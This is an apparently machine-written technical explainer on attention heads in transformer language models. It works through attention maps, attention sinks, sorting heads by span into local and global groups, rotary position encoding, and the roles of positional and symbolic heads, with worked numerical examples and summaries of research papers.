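# Local and global attention heads in language models: how to sort them, read their patterns and test what the patterns mean

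## What an attention map shows

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 in which attention heads move information from one token to another. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then mixes their contents in proportion to those weights. The head's attention map is a table of these weights, with one row per token.

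Researchers have studied these tables, usually as heat maps, for most of the transformer's history. Some heads put their weight on the last few tokens, and others on much earlier ones. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* that the two kinds of head together show where a model begins a new step of its reasoning and which tokens the later steps depend on. Knowing how the numbers in a map are computed helps in judging that claim.

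### One head, step by step

At each position in the text, the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there and any context the model has already mixed in. A head multiplies this vector by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers and the value as the content itself. These descriptions are metaphors, since training sets all three matrices and nobody assigns them a meaning.

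The score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the division, longer keys would produce more extreme scores. The next step would then give almost all the weight to the top score, and the gradients used for learning would shrink towards zero.

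Then comes the causal mask. A model that writes from left to right may not draw on text that comes later, so the head sets every score with $j > i$ to minus infinity. Finally the softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by the row's total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

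Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight, $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and $o_i$ is the mixture that the head produces at position $i$. Each row of $A$ sums to 1.

Take the text "Now add both sides", count each word as one token, and let the keys have four entries, so that the head divides by 2. Suppose the query of "sides" has dot products of 4, 0, 2 and 2 with the four keys. Halved, these become 2, 0, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.00, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83, and dividing by that total gives 0.53, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.20. With similar made-up scores for the other rows, the whole map is:

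| Reading token | Now | add | both | sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| add | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| sides | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

### Reading the picture

Each row of an attention map shows how strongly one token attends to the token in each column, meaning only how much weight it gives that token in a sum. The mask leaves the upper right half empty. The diagonal shows each token's attention to itself, and the cells just to its left show attention to the tokens immediately before, so a head that attends mainly to recent text produces a dark band there. A long, dark vertical stripe appears when many later tokens attend to the same earlier one, as they do to "Now".

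The top left corner of a map is weak evidence of what a head does, because the first few tokens have few tokens to attend to. The first can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1.00. It is also easy to be off by one row when comparing a map with the model's predictions. Each row shows what the head attends to from a token already in the text, and the head's output there feeds the prediction of the next token. In "both sides", the row for "both" therefore shows what the head attended to when it helped predict "sides", while the row for "sides" shows what it attended to once "sides" was in the text.

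### Where a head reads and what it carries

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector a head adds to its output. If the four tokens have the value vectors (0.1, 0), (3, 1), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the head's output at "sides" is about (0.66, 1.25). "Now" has more than half of the weight in that row, but it contributes only 0.05 to the first number and nothing to the second. "Both" has a weight of 0.20 and contributes 0.79 of the 1.25. Someone who had only the map would have wrongly picked "Now" as the main source.

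An attention map shows one head. A small early model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 144 heads (12 layers with 12 heads each), and larger models have many hundreds. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how each head adds its output to the residual stream, a running representation that all the layers share and that later layers read from. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes back. Two heads can therefore have identical maps but write quite different things.

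The shared sum also makes the column labels imprecise. By the middle layers, the vector at "both" already contains information from other tokens, so the label "both" gives the vector's position but only loosely describes its content. Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all.

### The attention sink

The example map has a stripe under "Now" because nearly every real map has one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across it while trying to save memory. They ran the model Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and let it keep only the latest 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text, rose to 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so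 the words themselves hardly mattered.

Their explanation starts from the softmax, which makes each row sum to 1 even when nothing in the earlier text is useful to the head. The spare weight tends to go to the first tokens, because every later token can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues called such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between the large weight a token receives and the little information it contributes, and not by high weight alone. The survey also lists delimiters and words with little meaning among the usual sinks, so a stripe in the middle of a text can be one too.

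*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common the pattern is, counting a head as having a sink if the first token received an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% still did on random strings of tokens, so the stripe probably doesn't reflect the content. The paper also found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds very little to a head's output.

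The sink therefore scales the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows algebraically that if the first token's value is close to zero, the output approximately equals the mixture the head would have made from the other tokens alone, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. In the worked example that factor is 0.47. For a head that puts 0.99 of its weight on the sink, the factor is 0.01, so the head outputs almost nothing.

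An experiment and a proof suggest that softmax causes attention sinks. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, and no sink appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink for an artificial task, in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model whose error on this task approaches zero must put almost all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. Otherwise, a noticeable share of the weight would fall on ordinary tokens, and their value vectors would have to be nearly zero to keep the output at zero, which would leave the head nothing to average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a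 sink only in some layer at some position. Attention based on ReLU, which turns negative scores into exact zeros, solves the same task without a sink.

The task is a toy, but some heads in working models behave similarly. Ran-Milo points to a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. A stripe on the first token of an attention map therefore usually indicates that the head is idle.

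### The catalogues of 2019

Sorting heads by how their attention maps look goes back to three papers from 2019, on models that are small by present standards. Two of the papers studied BERT, which fills in missing words and has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to tokens in both directions.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 passages of Wikipedia through BERT's 144 heads. Four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token and five on the next one. Others matched grammatical relations surprisingly well. In one head, direct objects attended most to their verbs 87% of the time, whereas guessing the word at the best fixed distance was right 40% of the time. But no single head did well at grammar as a whole. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, a pattern that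 became known four years later as the attention sink. Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to the separator was a way for a head to do nothing. In the direct-object head, words that weren't nouns attended mostly to the separator. Small changes in the attention to the separator also barely affected BERT's predictions.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied which heads mattered in translation models. They found positional heads, which attend to a neighbouring token, syntactic heads, which follow a grammatical relation, and one head in the first layer that picked out the rarest words in the sentence. By training an English–Russian model to shed heads, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads in its encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) while losing 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard translation score. The positional and syntactic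 heads were removed last. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still treats the existence of specialised heads and of many dispensable ones as the facts a theory has to explain.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted BERT's attention maps into five types: vertical, diagonal, a mixture of those two, blocks that follow sentence boundaries, and a heterogeneous remainder. Almost all the vertical stripes fell on BERT's special tokens, rather than on linguistically important words such as nouns, subjects or negations, as they had expected. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) repeated the comparison, replacing attention weights with a measure of how much each input token contributes to a head's result. The vertical and diagonal patterns faded, though nearby tokens still tended to contribute most, and the blocks remained visible.

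### The claim about local and global heads

Li and colleagues add one more quantity, token entropy, which comes from the model's predictions and has nothing to do with the map. Before each token the model assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

It is close to zero when the model is nearly sure what comes next and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, one candidate at 97% and three at 1% give 0.17, while four equally likely candidates give 1.39. (Some papers apply the same formula to a row of the attention map. That measures how widely a head spreads its weight, which is a different thing.)

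The claim concerns text that a model has written while reasoning, mainly answers to school mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues separate the heads with the shortest average reach from those with the longest and average the maps within each group. The short-range average shows a sawtooth near the diagonal. Inside a set phrase such as "by the way", the weight stays on the last few tokens. It jumps further back at the start of the next phrase, then closes in again. They interpret the teeth as marking phrase-like chunks. In the long-range average, a few columns stand out because many later positions attend to those tokens, which Li and colleagues describe as having broad downstream influence on the reasoning. They link the two patterns, reporting that the token that opens a chunk tends to have high entropy and that a heavily attended token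 tends to appear at the same place or soon after.

Only the sawtooth and the stripes are visible in a map. "Chunk" is an interpretation of the sawtooth, and "influence" is a causal claim about the stripes. Kovaleva and colleagues had an equally natural interpretation of stripes, but it failed when they checked it. Li and colleagues are more careful in the newest version of their paper, which says they do not treat attention maps as "complete causal decompositions of reasoning".

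## Sorting heads by how far back they look

Li and colleagues sort heads by span, the average distance a head looks back, weighted by attention. Computing it takes a few lines of code once the attention maps are available, but most software for running language models discards them.

### Getting the maps

A map has one cell per pair of tokens, so it grows with the square of the text's length. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads. Its maps hold about a billion weights for a text of 1,024 tokens, or 2 GB at two bytes each. They would take up 137 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention avoid storing whole maps by computing the weights in small blocks and discarding each block after use.

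Li and colleagues therefore ran each text twice. A fast program first generated the answer token by token. They then ran the prompt and answer together through the model in a single pass, using a slower implementation that keeps the attention maps. The causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier rows, so this pass gives the same weights as the original run, apart from rounding. The two runs must use exactly the same tokens, including any system instruction. Converting the answer to text and tokenizing it again can produce different tokens, which shifts every row that follows. In their training runs, the extra pass took 2.0% to 3.3% of each step's time.

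They analysed Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They sampled answers at temperature 0.7, which favours likely tokens somewhat more than the model's unadjusted probabilities do. They kept only the rows for tokens in the answer, because the prompt's rows cover reading the problem, not solving it. They kept the prompt's columns, so attention from an answer token to a number in the problem counts at its full distance. Their statistics come from 70 problems, but the maps in their main figure come from one, chosen because it had the shortest correct answer.

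During training they kept maps from only five evenly spaced layers in the middle third of the network. A model trained with attention signals from the middle layers averaged 39.2 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.1 without any attention signal, 36.6 with signals from the bottom third, 36.4 from the top third and 35.1 from layers spread over the whole network. The "global heads" in the training runs therefore come from a smaller pool than those in the analysis, which sorted every head in the model.

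### From map to groups

With $R$ for the set of positions in the answer, the span of a head is

$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

The inner sum is the average distance the head looks back from position $i$, and the outer sum averages this over the answer. In the previous section's map of "Now add both sides", if "Now add" is the prompt and "both sides" is the answer, the row for "both" gives 0.58 × 2 + 0.21 × 1 = 1.37 and the row for "sides" gives 0.53 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.93. The head's span is the average of the two, 1.65.

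Li and colleagues rank all heads by this number. They call the lowest 30% local and the highest 30% global, and leave out the middle 40%. They then average the maps within each group cell by cell, which gives two maps for the whole model.

Vig and Belinkov had already computed nearly the same average for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), with one important difference. Hu, Zhang and colleagues later borrowed the idea of a local group in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026). They tested how far back a set of local heads looks as one of several signals for when to correct a model's answer during generation, and found that token entropy was the most reliable signal.

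### What averaging hides

A head that puts half its weight on the previous token and half on a token 200 back has a span of 100.5, though it puts no weight on tokens about 100 back. Such mixtures seem to be normal. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. He excluded attention to sinks and sorted the rest by twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. The twelve covered 83% of this attention, and the other 17% went to function words at least 65 tokens back. In the median head, the main operation accounted for only 23% of the non-sink attention. When he merged the operations into broader families, 191 heads were almost purely local, while 674 mixed local attention with attention to tokens at least 65 back.

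The need for distant text also changes from token to token. *LoGo* (2026) describes a model that learns whether to use a short or a full reach for each token in each layer. Some tokens used the full reach in almost no layers and others in almost every layer. Sentence openings often used it more, while the later words of fixed phrases used it less. A permanent label on a head could not capture such differences, though they may not carry over to ordinary models, because this model learned to switch under a fixed budget.

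Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. *Prism Transformer* (2026) points out that, because the span is linear in the weights, averaging the spans of several heads gives the same number as averaging their maps and then taking the span. A jump in the local group's average distance could come from a few heads reaching far back or from many heads reaching slightly further. Rare behaviour also nearly disappears. In a group of 300 heads, one head that puts 0.9 of its weight on a single token adds only 0.003 to the corresponding cell of the averaged map. Anyone who finds a pattern in a group's average should check how many of its heads show it individually.

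### How the attention sink distorts the span

The attention sink causes the most serious error, because it usually sits at the start of the text, where a head's weight counts for the greatest distance. An almost idle head at position 500 might put 90% of its weight on token 1 and 10% on the previous token. Its span there is 0.9 × 499 + 0.1 × 1 = 449.2. The head from the example above, which does draw on a token 200 back, has a span of 100.5, so sorting by span ranks the idle head as far more global.

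More generally, if a head gives a share $a$ of its weight to token 1 and looks back an average distance $r$ with the rest, its span at position $i$ is

$$a(i-1) + (1-a)r$$

At position 500, with $a$ = 0.6 and $r$ = 20, the span is 307.4. Raising $r$ fivefold to 100 adds 32, while raising the sink's share $a$ from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 48. For heads like these, the span mostly measures how much weight the sink gets.

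The values in that example are realistic. Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2's heads gave the first token 57% of their attention on average, and some gave it more than 97%. Oskin found that sinks received 60% of all raw attention in Mistral-7B, with 84% in layer 2 but only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. Xiao and colleagues found that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in every layer except the bottom two. A raw sort will therefore tend to class heads in the lowest layers as local partly because they lack a strong sink.

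Li and colleagues' formula sums from the first token, so it counts all the weight on the sink. A very low span is still good evidence that a head is local, since at position 500 a head with a span under 10 can have at most about 2% of its weight on token 1. But a high span could mean that the head reads distant tokens or that it is idle. If most heads use the sink, too few will have low spans to fill the local group, and the lowest 30% will include some that use the sink too.

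Idle heads probably weaken the global average more than they distort it. Their maps are nearly blank outside the sink's column, so they make the other stripes fainter but add few of their own. Li and colleagues' training results fit this. When they used the global group's average to choose which tokens to emphasise, the average score was 38.2, against 36.7 when they averaged all heads. For the local group, the scores were 38.6 and 36.6. The sort evidently picks out something useful, but these results can't show whether a sort that left out the sink would do better.

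### Removing the sink

The repair is to delete the sink's column and rescale what remains so that it sums to 1 again. Here are four invented heads at position 500:

| Where the weight goes | Raw span | Span without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 90% token 1, 10% previous token | 449.2 | 1 |
| 60% token 1, 20% the token 200 back, 20% previous token | 339.6 | 100.5 |
| 40% token 1, 60% previous token | 200.2 | 1 |
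| 50% the token 200 back, 50% previous token | 100.5 | 100.5 |

The last of the four heads is the most local by raw span. Excluding the sink makes it tie for the most global, and reduces the span to 1 for the two heads that attend only to the sink and the previous token.

Rescaling each row separately creates a new problem, because a row with 99% of its weight on the sink has almost nothing left to measure. Suppose a head does this at one position, with the last 1% going to a token 300 back, and at another position puts all its weight on a token 2 back. Rescaling the rows and averaging them gives a span of 151, nearly all of it from that stray 1%. It is better to divide once, at the end:

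$$\tilde d = \frac{\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \le i,\; j \notin S} A_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \le i,\; j \notin S} A_{ij}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of sink tokens. Each row now counts in proportion to the attention it gives to tokens outside $S$, and the same head gets a span of about 5. Vig and Belinkov measured distance this way in 2019, leaving out the first token. They also measured the entropy of each row. For that they rescaled the rows, unlike for distance, and skipped any row with more than 90% of its weight on the first token. GPT-2's deepest layers still had the longest average distance with the first token left out, so the sink doesn't fully explain which heads look far back.

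Deciding what belongs in $S$ takes judgment. Oskin excluded the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions, all line breaks and any token with more than 5% of the attention in its passage. These rules suit novels, but in a short mathematics problem the first 64 tokens may be most of the question, which a far-reading head might attend to. The 5% rule could also remove the heavily attended tokens that Li and colleagues want to find. It is safer to identify sink tokens by something other than attention, such as their very small value vectors or the size of their vectors in the residual stream. In layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the start-of-text token's vector was 614 times as long as the median token's and the first line break's was 712 times as long, while later line breaks had vectors of ordinary length.

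It also helps to report how often each head is idle, since the repaired span hides this. Oskin counted a head as abstaining at a position when at least 90% of its attention weight went to sinks. The median head abstained at 3.8% of positions, and a quarter of heads abstained at 22.6% or more.

### Text length and the 30% cut

Even without a sink, the span depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its weight evenly over everything so far has an average distance of 49.5 at position 100 and 499.5 at position 1,000, while a previous-token head stays at 1. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) gives an example from a model that can attend in both directions. A head that always splits its weight equally between the first and last tokens of a sentence has an average distance of about 12 in sentences of about 24 tokens, regardless of their content.

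Text length can also reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose one head always looks 50 tokens back, while another puts 20% of its weight on token 1 and the rest on the previous token. The second head's raw span is 20.8 at position 101, which makes it the more local of the two, but 100.8 at position 501, which makes it the more global. Pooling short and long answers therefore mixes two orderings. One remedy is to compare heads over the same range of positions. *Prism Transformer*, for instance, reports distances only for the second half of the context window, where every token has plenty of text before it.

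A ranking of heads is more credible if it stays stable across texts. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Jeon and Ham, 2026) ranked heads by average distance in 700 samples and found a mean correlation of 0.94 between the rankings. Its models fill in masked words in any order and attend in both directions, so the figure may not apply to models that write from left to right. Stability also doesn't show that a head is useful, since a head that does little in every text would produce a stable ranking too.

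The 30% cut has no special justification. Li and colleagues offer it as an example value, and Jeon and Ham took the top and bottom 25% within each layer. Ranking within layers makes every layer contribute equally, whereas ranking over the whole model can fill a group mostly from a few layers. Any fixed percentage will also produce a full group even if the model has too few heads of that kind. In Oskin's census, 191 almost purely local heads make up 19% of the model. A 30% group there would have 307 members, so even with a perfect sort, more than a third of them would be heads that mix local and distant attention. Plotting all the spans would show whether there is a natural gap, and repeating the analysis at 20% and 40% would show whether the cut affects the result.

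### Other ways to sort

Jeon and Ham's measure, the centre of mass, is the span with distance counted in both directions and averaged over the steps in which the model fills in the text. It takes equally little compute and is just as easily distorted by attention sinks. Switching off the heads it marked as global hurt their models' use of distant evidence more than switching off the local ones, so in those models the ranking has some connection to what heads do.

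A simpler rule measures the share of attention that falls outside a recent window. *PRISM* (2026) gives a formula for this share and counts a head as a retrieval head, meaning one that needs the distant text, if the share exceeds about 10%. All distances beyond the window count equally, so the score can't grow without limit as the text gets longer. But the idle head with 90% of its weight on token 1 scores 0.9, so it counts as a retrieval head. The head that attends 200 tokens back scores zero if the window is 256 tokens.

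Sorting heads by what they attend to avoids the sink. Researchers hide a fact in a long text, ask the model for it, and look for heads that attend to the fact when the model copies it into the answer. *DySCO* (2026) describes retrieval heads found this way as typically fewer than 5% of all heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also defines them by attention to a known target. This is a good way to find heads that retrieve facts, but it will miss heads that use distant text for other purposes, and it only works on texts where the location of the right answer is known.

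The DuoAttention method (2024) sorts heads by their effect on the model's output. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) applies a version of it to a model with 510 million parameters, in which groups of four heads share their keys and values. Each group gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that blends attention over the full text with attention over only the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. Training adjusts only the gates, to keep the model's internal representations close to the original ones, with a small penalty on open gates. A gate stays open only if the group's access to distant text matters enough to outweigh the penalty. An idle head loses nothing under the restricted version, which still includes the first tokens, so it is correctly classed as local.

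This kind of sorting is used to save memory, because the model doesn't need to store most of the text for a local head. According to *PRISM*, DuoAttention marks about 25% of heads as retrieval heads in models where every head has its own keys and values, and about 50% where heads share them. Later methods were designed to sort heads more accurately or with less work. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) uses only the model's query and key weights, so it needs no sample text.

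Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, question whether a fixed ranking can work at all. Restricting some heads changes what the others receive, so a head that looked dispensable beforehand may matter afterwards. They restricted heads in four Qwen3 models to the latest 1,024 tokens and compared six fixed rankings with a search that tried out combinations of heads and kept those that preserved the model's ability to find hidden facts. These are the scores on such tasks for the eight-billion-parameter model, which scored 99.1 before any change:

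| Heads restricted | Best of six fixed rankings | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| 50% | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| 75% | 64.9 | 72.7 |
| 87.5% | 33.9 | 42.5 |

The fixed rankings nearly match the search when at least half the heads keep their full reach, but do worse when fewer do. Across the four models, 26% to 30% of the heads that the search restricted at the 25% level were not restricted at the 50% level. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since a limited search can find different combinations that work about equally well. Still, it suggests that whether a model needs a head's long reach depends partly on the other heads.

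Labels from these memory-saving methods don't transfer directly to the work of Li and colleagues, who want to describe patterns within an answer to a school mathematics problem, some of them only a few tokens wide. A window of 1,024 tokens can contain the entire answer, so a head could count as local in *BOSCH* and still attend from the last line of a solution to the first. The span is a reasonable measure for describing these patterns if it excludes the sink and compares heads over the same positions.

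## Why some heads stay near and others reach far

In the first section's formula, a score depends only on a query and a key, not on the distance between the two tokens. If two earlier tokens had identical keys, a head would give them equal weight, even if one were 2 tokens back and the other 2,000. Most current models therefore add position through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which lets a head favour a particular distance or largely ignore distance. Training determines which heads do which. In many recent models, the designers also set in advance how far back whole layers can attend.

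### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE splits every query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before taking the dot product, the head turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $\ell$ turns by $\theta_\ell$ per token, so a query at position $i$ has turned by $i\theta_\ell$ and a key at position $j$ by $j\theta_\ell$. The angle between them has changed by $\theta_\ell(i-j)$. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so the total over all pairs is

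$$\sum_{\ell} c_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell\,(i-j) + \varphi_\ell\big)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and $\varphi_\ell$ is the angle between them before either is rotated. Both come from the vectors at the two tokens. With the usual settings, the fastest pair completes a circle in six or seven tokens, and the slowest takes more than 50,000.

Take a head with just two pairs, one turning 60° per token and the other 0.1°, and let $c_\ell$ be 3 throughout. Suppose training has set the fast pair so that its arrows line up at a distance of one token, whatever the words are. In the slow pair, the arrows start out aligned if the earlier token matches what the query seeks, and at right angles if it doesn't. The pairs then add these amounts to the score:

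| Distance | Fast pair | Slow pair, matching token | Slow pair, other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −3.00 | 3.00 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −0.04 |
| 100 | −3.00 | 2.95 | −0.52 |

The fast pair favours the previous token. It would be useless for finding a matching word, because a match would add 3 points to the score at one distance and subtract 3 points three tokens further back. The slow pair can't single out the previous token, since it gives distances of 1 and 2 similar scores. But a head that used only the slow pair would give a matching token 100 positions back about 19 times the weight of a non-matching neighbour.

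The fast pair also gives distance 7 the same high score as distance 1. A second fast pair, turning 90° per token and also peaking at distance 1, would contribute −3 at distance 7 and cancel the false peak. The two pairs would next peak together at distance 13. Real heads have dozens of pairs, which can cancel many more false peaks.

### Heads that look a fixed distance back

A head that always attends to the token a fixed distance back draws a line parallel to the diagonal of its map. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, call this line a slash. For an offset $\Delta$ and a text of $N$ tokens, they average the weight along the line:

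$$\frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N} A_{i,\,i-\Delta}$$

A head is slash-dominant at an offset if the share of its attention at that offset, averaged over many texts, reaches a threshold $\kappa$. In tests with $\kappa$ set to 0.1 and 500 texts of 6,000 tokens, Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all had slash-dominant heads at offsets below 5. The tests left out the first four positions because of the attention sink. The threshold is lenient, since a head can pass it with 90% of its weight elsewhere. *WavePrune* (2026) has a stricter definition, under which nearly every row must put nearly all its weight on the token at the chosen offset.

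Cheng and colleagues then fed the models 6,000 random tokens at a time. Most of the heads kept more than half of their original slash score, and many scored higher than on real text. The pattern evidently doesn't depend on what the text means.

In the worked example, the fast pair favours one distance only because its starting angle is the same for every token. For that to happen, the queries must all point in nearly the same direction as one another, and so must the keys. In each of the three models, a single direction accounted for over 90% of the total squared length of either the queries or the keys, averaged over the slash-dominant heads. The figure was lower for other heads. For the first layer, Cheng and colleagues traced this alignment to a component that all token vectors share in Gemma and Llama, and to a large constant that Qwen adds to its queries and keys.

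To test the pairs directly, they divided the 64 into fast, medium and slow groups and stopped six pairs in one group from turning. Slash scores fell most when they stopped fast pairs, mildly for medium pairs and least for slow ones.

A fixed offset can also be long. Some heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had slashes at offsets of 804, 937 and 1,934, which also appeared when the input was random text. These slashes were faint, with an average weight of about 0.001, only a few times the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly.

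The paper proves that training can produce such a head in a two-layer model that reads examples of a rule, each an input followed by its label, and must then label a new input. Under gradient descent, the first layer learns to put almost all its attention weight on the previous token, which attaches each input to its label. The second layer then finds the label whose input matches the new one. The proof assumes that all tokens share a component and that the cosines of the fast pairs add up to a sharp spike at one distance. It also restricts the first layer's queries and keys to the shared component, so content can't affect where that layer attends. The theorem therefore shows that training finds the right offset under these conditions, but not why a model free to use content would devote some heads to position.

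A head that always attends one token back has the same reach at every position, so such heads can't produce Li and colleagues' sawtooth on their own. Some of the local heads must also respond to content.

### Position and content

Shuffling the text separates the two influences more directly. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) keep the query fixed and rearrange the earlier tokens. A head is positional if its scores stay at the same positions, and symbolic if they move with the tokens. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly.

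For real models, the test is to swap blocks of text and measure how closely the attention weights fit each description. In Gemma-2-2b-it, given 256 sentences that pair a name with a colour, heads in early layers were mostly positional and those in late layers mostly symbolic. When each RoPE speed was examined separately, slow dimension pairs behaved symbolically and fairly fast ones positionally. At the fastest speeds, some heads scored high on both measures, which means their attention was nearly even.

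One experiment tested whether speed causes the difference by training one-layer models with a single rotation speed each. Models with slow rotation failed to fetch the token at a given position, while those with fast rotation failed to find a given symbol. However, whether a head uses position is separate from how far it reaches. A symbolic head has a short span in a text where the matches are close together and a long one where they are far apart, so its span depends on the text as much as on the head.

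In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) followed both kinds of head as they trained a 12-layer model, with one head per layer, on two puzzles. In the number task, the last token is the number of steps to go back. The token there may be another number, which is followed in the same way, for up to four hops, until the path ends at a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair of letters, and the second letter is the first letter of the pair to visit next.

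Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads. The number task needed positional heads to make the hops and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. The model learned the one-hop number task first, then two, three and four hops as more positional heads formed, but it learned all lengths of the letter task at nearly the same time.

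The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, whereas the number model barely generalized to longer inputs. The paper explains this with a bound for a head that has one rotating pair. To distinguish $n$ positions, the pair must spread them around a single circle, so neighbouring positions are only $360°/n$ apart. The gap between the best and second-best scores is then at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, or 0.197 for 10 tokens and 0.002 for 100. Symbols don't crowd together as the text grows, because their number stays the same.

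Three commercial models, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed the same difference when they answered one-hop puzzles without reasoning first. With 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on numbers and above 65% on letters. These results fit the theory but are weaker evidence for it, because Urrutia and colleagues couldn't inspect the models' heads, and real heads combine many speeds.

### What a model gains from having both

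Restricting some heads to a short window saves computation. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that it can also let a model do things it otherwise couldn't, even though a head with full reach can always attend to nearby tokens. They study formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. A model recognises a language if it correctly classifies every string, however long. Their models store numbers with limited precision and have no position encoding, and each head attends only to tokens before the current one.

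Global attention corresponds exactly to logical formulas built from the operator "at some earlier position", and attention to the previous token alone corresponds to formulas built from "at the previous position". A model with both kinds of head corresponds to formulas that can use both operators.

Neither kind can replace the other. For example, a global model can recognise strings that start with the letter *a*, because only the first token has nothing before it, and the model can check whether an earlier token is both an *a* and first. A local model with a window of $k$ tokens and $L$ layers can use at most the last $kL$ tokens, so it can't tell apart two longer strings that differ only in their first letter.

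A local model can recognize strings that end with *a* by reading the previous token when it reaches the end. A global model can find an *a* somewhere in the string but can't check that it came last. At each token, a left-to-right model has access only to what came before, which is enough to test whether the token is first but not whether it is last.

A model with both local and global heads can recognise patterns that a model with only one kind can't. It can find *ab* anywhere in a string, for example, by using local heads to check whether each *b* comes right after an *a*, and global heads to check whether any earlier *b* did. Even with both kinds, a model can't recognise balanced brackets nested two deep.

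In the proof, the smallest window also has an advantage. A head that attends to four tokens without position information can't identify which came last, whereas stacked heads with a window of one can reach back one token per layer. However, replacing one head with a window of $k$ may take $k$ layers. Position encodings that identify the previous token could remove the advantage.

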